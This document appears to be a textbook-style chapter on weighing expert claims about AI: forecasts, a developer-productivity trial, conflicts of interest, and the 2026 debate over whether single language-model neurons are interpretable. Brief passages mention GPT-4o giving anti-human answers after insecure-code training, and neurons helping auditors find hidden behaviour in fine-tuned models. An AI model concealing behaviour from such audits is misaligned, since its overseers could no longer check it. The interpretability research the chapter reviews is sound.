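The long list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues is a fairly good example of expert agreement that counts as evidence. Its authors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several non-profit organisations and universities, and employees of rival companies have little reason to repeat one another's views. But all the authors work on interpretability, and Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract money. Their agreement that the problems are unsolved is therefore better evidence than their agreement that the problems are worth funding would be.

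### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events of all kinds. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). The table shows, for four questions about AI, the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

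| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. That seems to favour the experts, but the four results are far from independent, since improvements in language models contributed to all of them. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost \$3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted \$4.50, but it cost \$7.50. Some of the experts'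 advantage on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the 3rd percentile of participants, so the tournament doesn't support Mizrahi's claim in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, so a good record on short-term questions is little help in choosing whom to believe about the distant future.

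The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between its first survey in mid-2025 and another in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters came to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists also predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how many hours a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the forecasters again seem to have guessed too low.

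In the same survey, the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047, assuming that it comes this century. But the question was when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. Readers had found an error in how *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, presented another question of this kind, and the institute corrected its report. It is worth reading the exact question before quoting a survey of experts.

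*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what laboratory heads say about imminent superintelligence. This gap doesn't show that the laboratory heads are wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI. The laboratory heads' own track records are also hard to check. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them.

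### The developer trial

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 programmers to list 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The researchers, at METR, then calculated

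$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

so that −50% would mean AI halves the time. They also asked for predictions from the programmers and from outside experts, who had a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to \$50 for an accurate guess. METR (2026) later reported on a second experiment, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The table gives 95% intervals for the measured values.

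| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' prediction | −24% |
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, original programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The programmers expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it took 119. After months of first-hand experience, they still believed AI had saved them time. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, but many of these were specific to experienced people working on large, mature projects.

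People still sometimes quote the slowdown as if it described AI in general. METR now thinks AI probably speeds up such programmers, though it can't say by how much. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers in the second experiment held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part at all. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR regards its figures as a probable lower bound on the benefit. Cutting pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour may have made the problem worse.

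### Builders, explainers and forecasters

The trial also suggests that credentials don't guarantee accurate judgments. Machine-learning experts know far more than economists about how language models work, but the two groups' predictions were one percentage point apart, and both were wrong by more than 50 percentage points. The programmers knew their own projects better than anyone and still misjudged how a new tool affected their work. Superforecasters are good at predicting events in general but did worse than AI experts at predicting the olympiad and benchmark results.

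Building a model, explaining what it has learned and predicting its effects are different skills, and being expert enough to contribute to one is weak evidence of expertise in the others. This is true of an engineer who predicts what AI will do to law firms, and also of a labour economist who denies that a language model can reason.

### Who gains from a claim

Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because the companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. But the difference is large enough to justify asking who funded the research.

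Nearly everyone who speaks about AI has some stake in it. Laboratories sell the systems they describe, and both enthusiasm and alarm can make a product seem powerful. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, charges that laboratory leaders ask for regulation but stop asking once someone tries to introduce it. Investors and start-ups may lose money if new rules slow development. Campaigners need the public to worry, and critics of the industry gain readers by exposing its exaggerations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, admits in an essay on interpretability that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his account of the field's history.

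If an expert stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. If it did, we would have to reject both sides of most disputes about AI. Statements against an expert's own interest deserve more weight, because the expert had a reason not to make them.

### The claim that the black box was "resolved"

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter. It said that although advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, recent advances had "resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm later made the same claim to the British Parliament, and its partner Martin Casado made it to a forum at the US Senate. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that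 Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the letter.

A reader who had never heard of a sparse autoencoder could have found reasons to doubt the claim. The letter didn't name any of the advances, so there was no argument to assess. The claim was about interpretability, but several signatories had their excellent credentials in building software or in economics. The firm also had a large financial stake in AI. In a 2024 letter opposing California's AI safety bill, Andreessen Horowitz said it had over \$35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

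Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Lovely's *Lies and deception* quotes him as calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Nanda had an interest too, since nobody would need his team if the problem were solved. Casado's and Carmack's concessions are therefore better evidence than his rebuttal. Casado acknowledged under pressure that the statement wasn't true, and Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

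Going by Carmack's explanation, his signature added no evidence for the claim. If he signed without checking it, he would have signed whether or not it was true, and the second fraction in Goldman's formula is 1. Outsiders could not have known this in 2023, but it is a good reason not to count each name under an open letter as a separate judgement of every sentence in it. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

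### "Nobody understands how AI works"

Some people who build AI make nearly the opposite claim. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have acknowledged that the field doesn't understand current AI. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that we don't know how AIs think, then adds, "Or at least, we don't know much."

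Wiblin's second version is the accurate one, as long as it refers to the learned algorithms and not to the recipe or the arithmetic. The title of a LessWrong forum post, *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, overstates how little is known, but the text is accurate and mentions "some insights" from interpretability. The post also has a political aim. It recommends spreading the message because a more worried public would support regulation, and it states that it has no hard data on what the public believes.

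Several people objected in the comments. One pointed out that breeders can't readily explain why a new plant variety has its traits, and that how most drugs act is similarly hard to explain. Telling the public that we have "no idea" how plants and drugs work would be at least a little misleading. Others replied that farmers have bred plants for thousands of years, which rules out many dangers, and that a drug harms only the people who take it. These technologies do have a better safety record, but that doesn't justify the phrase "no idea", because lacking evidence about safety is different from lacking knowledge about mechanisms.

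Another commenter compared language models with weather and rocket exhaust, which nobody can reduce to a diagram with a handful of labelled parts. Engineers can't steer exhaust once it has left the engine, but they can redesign the rocket. Developers can likewise change a model through training, often predictably. For example, models that play chess well have always had plenty of chess in their training data. This is a fair objection to the inference that developers have no control over a model they can't explain. But training can also have unintended effects, such as the anti-human answers GPT-4o gave after training on insecure code.

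Yudkowsky and Soares defend the stronger wording by comparing language models with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said what every number in the program meant. But they also describe a case in which researchers partly understood a language model. Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and researchers at the laboratory Transluce found strong activations associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauds the demonstration but adds that fixing such an error in a five-line program would have been trivial. Almost nothing about language models is understood by Deep Blue's standard, but people who hear "nobody understands" don't know that the speaker is using that standard.

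Companies can also use the phrase to avoid answering questions. *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message* objects that companies can say a system is unknowable whenever they would rather not give evidence. Tech Policy Press's *The Black Box Myth* makes a similar complaint about the stories the industry tells, though it accepts that tracing how a model links its words is difficult. A simple check is to ask whether the question was about the learned mechanism. A company may not know why its chatbot insulted someone, but it knows or can look up what instructions it gave the chatbot, what it changed in the last round of training and which tests it ran before release.

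### When qualified experts disagree

Two people can pass all of Goldman's checks and still contradict each other. It then helps to find out what kind of disagreement they have, because more data will settle only some kinds.

Whether AI made experienced programmers faster in early 2025 was a question of fact, and a trial answered it better than economists' opinions could. People who disagree about a fact should be able to name an observation that would change their minds. If they can't, they may mean different things by the same word. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FutureSearch requires only that machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more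 cheaply than people. A forecaster could give a much earlier date for AGI under FutureSearch's definition than under the panel's without changing any belief about AI.

Experts sometimes describe the same thing at different levels. A physicist and a mechanic can both give true accounts of a car's differential, the gears that let its wheels turn at different speeds, but only the mechanic's account helps someone who wants to know what the gears do. The rotating helix and the bag of heuristics were partly descriptions at different levels, and the late 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be interpreted raises the same issue.

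Others agree about how the system works but disagree about the implications. Nearly everyone in the LessWrong discussion accepted that researchers don't know most of the algorithms inside language models. They differed over how dangerous that is, whether control through training is enough, and what to tell the public. One commenter suggested separating what experts understand, what the public thinks experts understand, and which message would correct the public's impression. Interpretability researchers have expertise only in the first question.

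If experts still disagree about facts and a decision can't wait, combining their forecasts is usually better than picking a favourite expert. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation. But combining forecasts cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Nearly everyone's forecast for the mathematical olympiad was too low, so averaging the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% still gives only about 5%.

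## Worked case: the 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

For several years, most interpretability researchers thought they couldn't understand a language model by studying its neurons one at a time. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the view he was rejecting. Some readers called the essay historic, while others thought it changed little. Over the next six weeks or so, three teams published measurements that bear on his argument.

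### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described one of its neurons, 4e:55, which responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Such neurons make a computation harder to trace, because we can't tell from 4e:55's activity alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

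The leading explanation was superposition. The world contains far more concepts than a network has neurons, so a network might save space by storing unrelated concepts on the same neurons, as long as those concepts rarely occur together. Suppose it has only two numbers in which to store three features, and gives each feature a direction 120° away from the other two:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

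To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds up the results and sets a negative total to zero. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both look half as strong as they are. All three features also change the first stored number, which makes that number look polysemantic.

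However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses. If two neurons each hold a mixture of the same two quantities, each neuron responds to both quantities, even though each quantity could have its own neuron.

If superposition was the cause, researchers had to separate the features before they could study the network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this with a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. They had little hope of interpreting individual neurons. The paper's announcement describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron in their model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

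### The V shape

Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate 4e:55 and decided that they had a single thing in common, a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron is also active for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It isn't active for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

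The dobermann and the snail matter because people can find something in common in almost any set of pictures once they have seen them all. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines a neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, then reveals that all four come from Italy. The Italian connection would be a real discovery if the neuron were also active for Italian coffee machines and inactive for Japanese sports cars; otherwise, "Italian" would only be a label for those four items. A more convincing test of 4e:55 than a selection of pictures would be to keep the object the same and vary the angle of its outline.

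Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its meanings unrelated. In another case, a neuron in a large language model was active for "pr" but also for strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and for some Bengali text. The web addresses decoded to words with "pr", and the Bengali translated to words with "pr" too.

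Besides rereading pictures, he retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been interpretable. After retraining, by his count, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. This is a good reason to think that a shortage of neurons didn't make the original ones hard to interpret, though the percentage depends on what he counts as easy.

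Cammarata also withdrew the example that introduced superposition to the field. He and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recombined it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

### What the 90% counts

The essay's main numbers for language models come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

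A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the simplest MLP, activations can't be negative, but Qwen uses the variant called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two numbers from its input, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing the first through a function:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

SiLU works roughly as a gate. It is close to zero when $g$ is strongly negative and close to $g$ when $g$ is strongly positive. When the gate is open, $u$ determines the activation's sign. One neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Cammarata judges these two poles separately, so a neuron with one job at each pole may have two jobs in total. If 90% of poles had one main job and the poles were independent, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

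News reports often compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. The earlier figure comes from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2, then tried to predict its activations from the description alone. For 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%, the description accounted for more than half of the variation in activations. The two projects differed in nearly every respect, but Hindustan Times reports a third figure that makes the comparison a little fairer.

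| | 2023 | 2026, same model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What they counted | All neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | Description predicts over half the variation | One main meaning | One main job |

The model is the same in the first two columns, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different criterion or both. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, far too small to explain the rise. The change of criterion could matter a great deal. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The label "the Titanic" correctly describes what the neuron mainly responds to but would predict those weak activations badly, so the neuron could pass the 2026 criterion and fail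 the 2023 one.

The 2023 descriptions also left out how a neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron active on full stops, which could be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences. Similarly, Cammarata's tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that some of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat".

Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact number. He says it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single thing, and that he included it because early readers wanted a rough figure. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures.

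### Enthusiasm and objections

Ball wrote that the day of publication might be among the most important in the history of deep learning, and another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, said it was possibly "a major moment in scientific history". They hoped researchers could study a network directly, without first training a second network to untangle it, and could have AI agents do most of the work. Ball also warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about what follows. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi collects the reactions and quotes a reader who noticed that the excitement came mostly from people at OpenAI outside interpretability, while specialists, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. By the usual criteria for judging experts, the specialists' less enthusiastic view deserves more weight. It also matters that Goodfire, which investors valued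 at \$1.25 billion in February, gains if people believe the claim.

Specialists already knew part of the claim. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had shown that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *NeuronScope*, released in January 2026, shows how much the definition matters. It splits a neuron's activations into distinct patterns and describes each one separately. In three open models, these descriptions matched the activations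 better than a single description did. Two people can agree on when a neuron is active but count its meanings differently, if one sees a single job with offshoots and the other sees several patterns.

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had one job. Understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons work in combination. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. In Llama's addition, a less dramatic case, the rotation appeared only in what groups of neurons wrote together. Goodfire's own earlier work also supports the objection. One example in *the world inside neural networks* is a model whose output shows where a car is. When researchers moved the model's activations in a straight line from one position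 of the car to another, the output became garbled along the way, or the car jumped to a different place.

### Switching off the weak activations

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, an increase of that size would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

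This result supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations. It doesn't show that weak ones never matter, since an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on rare inputs. testingthewaters points out that the result depends heavily on which texts Goodfire used.

Tigges and colleagues then avoided the question of what counts as one concept by grouping a neuron's activations by circuit. They traced which earlier neurons had caused each activation and which later ones it affected, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledged that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", which is a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

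They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested what people could do with them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text seldom mentions ships, so "something about ships" would pick out the Titanic neuron's passages almost as well as "the Titanic" would. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about the *Lusitania*. Even with 95% accuracy, most alarms could be false in everyday monitoring. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time in both directions, 10,000 passages give 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

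The simulation test is more demanding, because it requires the right strength at each token. The researchers switched a neuron off, which raised the loss, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. The result was roughly

$$\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}} = 0.73,$$

where each $L$ is a loss and $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the lowest one this kind of replacement could achieve. The descriptions thus recovered 73% of the damage that they could have repaired. Agents could also write texts that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which is good evidence that they had understood what drives it. But these tests concern neurons taken individually. If someone replaced every neuron's activations at once, the remaining errors could add up or interact.

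### What a neuron writes

The standard way to describe a neuron is to list the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program published on 23 November, asked instead what the neuron contributes. Each neuron has a fixed vector $w$ and adds

$$a \times w$$

to the vector that passes from layer to layer. The activation $a$ changes with the input, but $w$ never does. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it has two unrelated jobs, but judged by its output, it has one. The automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention John at all.

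Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually took many neurons, but most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact. The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons. It doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the John neuron would pass their test even if someone counted it as polysemantic. The finding fits better with another idea in his essay, that a neuron's function is its effect on the information flowing through the network.

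The result also depends on the method used to read the vectors, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates vectors inside a model into the words they stand for by averaging their effects over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are very noisy and corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens. Repeating the count with that version would show whether the 1% figure holds.

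Even if each neuron has a single job, superposition may still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the vector that passes between layers but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B make superposition in that vector plausible. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a vector of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap.

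### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep for a fixed 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models had to keep more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

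| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Spending one second on each neuron that the largest Gemma needs for a single token would take 79 hours. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a whole computation, but less serious for AI agents and for anyone studying one behaviour, which may involve far fewer neurons.

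The study also qualifies the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Goodfire left it untouched. If its neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to few distinct tokens largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is not yet known whether this also happens in the model Goodfire studied.

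The study counts how many neurons a model needs. A model could need 286,000 neurons and every one could still be perfectly readable, so despite its title, the study doesn't rule out that language models are clean in Cammarata's sense.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* is more direct counter-evidence. It found that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and easier-to-interpret explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata might reply that older architectures learned badly, as InceptionV1 did. That would defend his account of modern networks but not a claim about neural networks in general.

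### Which parts of the claim hold up

"Neural networks are already clean" combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

| Claim | Standing | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes | Supported by selected pictures | Whether its activation follows the angle when the object stays the same |
| Strong activations do most of the work | Supported for average loss; the share varies by model | The same test on reasoning, unusual inputs and more models |
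| Short descriptions predict strong activations | Supported in one model | Near misses instead of random text |
| About 90% of poles have one job | Depends on the definition | Independent raters who apply a rule fixed in advance |
| Neurons seldom write two unrelated concepts at once | Supported in sampled cases | A random sample and a second way of reading the vectors |
| Superposition doesn't explain polysemantic neurons | Supported for InceptionV1, open for language models | Tracking many neurons through training |
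| Readable neurons make the whole network understandable | Largely untested | Predictions and audits that succeed because of the neurons |

The planned follow-up to the study of 23 models is a labelling experiment on the 90%. To be informative, it should report how often raters agree and how the result changes when weaker activations are included. It should also test a network with random weights, since descriptions of untrained networks can score well too.

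To test for superposition, researchers could follow neurons that end up with several meanings and record when each meaning appears. Recursive generalization predicts that a new meaning will start close to an old one. If many new meanings don't, and later neurons can recover each concept from a combination of neurons, superposition would be the better explanation.

The last claim matters most for safety, and there is some early evidence on it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Those audits compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, but for a flaw that arose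 during the original training, there is no clean earlier version to compare with. A better test would give two teams the same flawed model and give only one team descriptions of its neurons.
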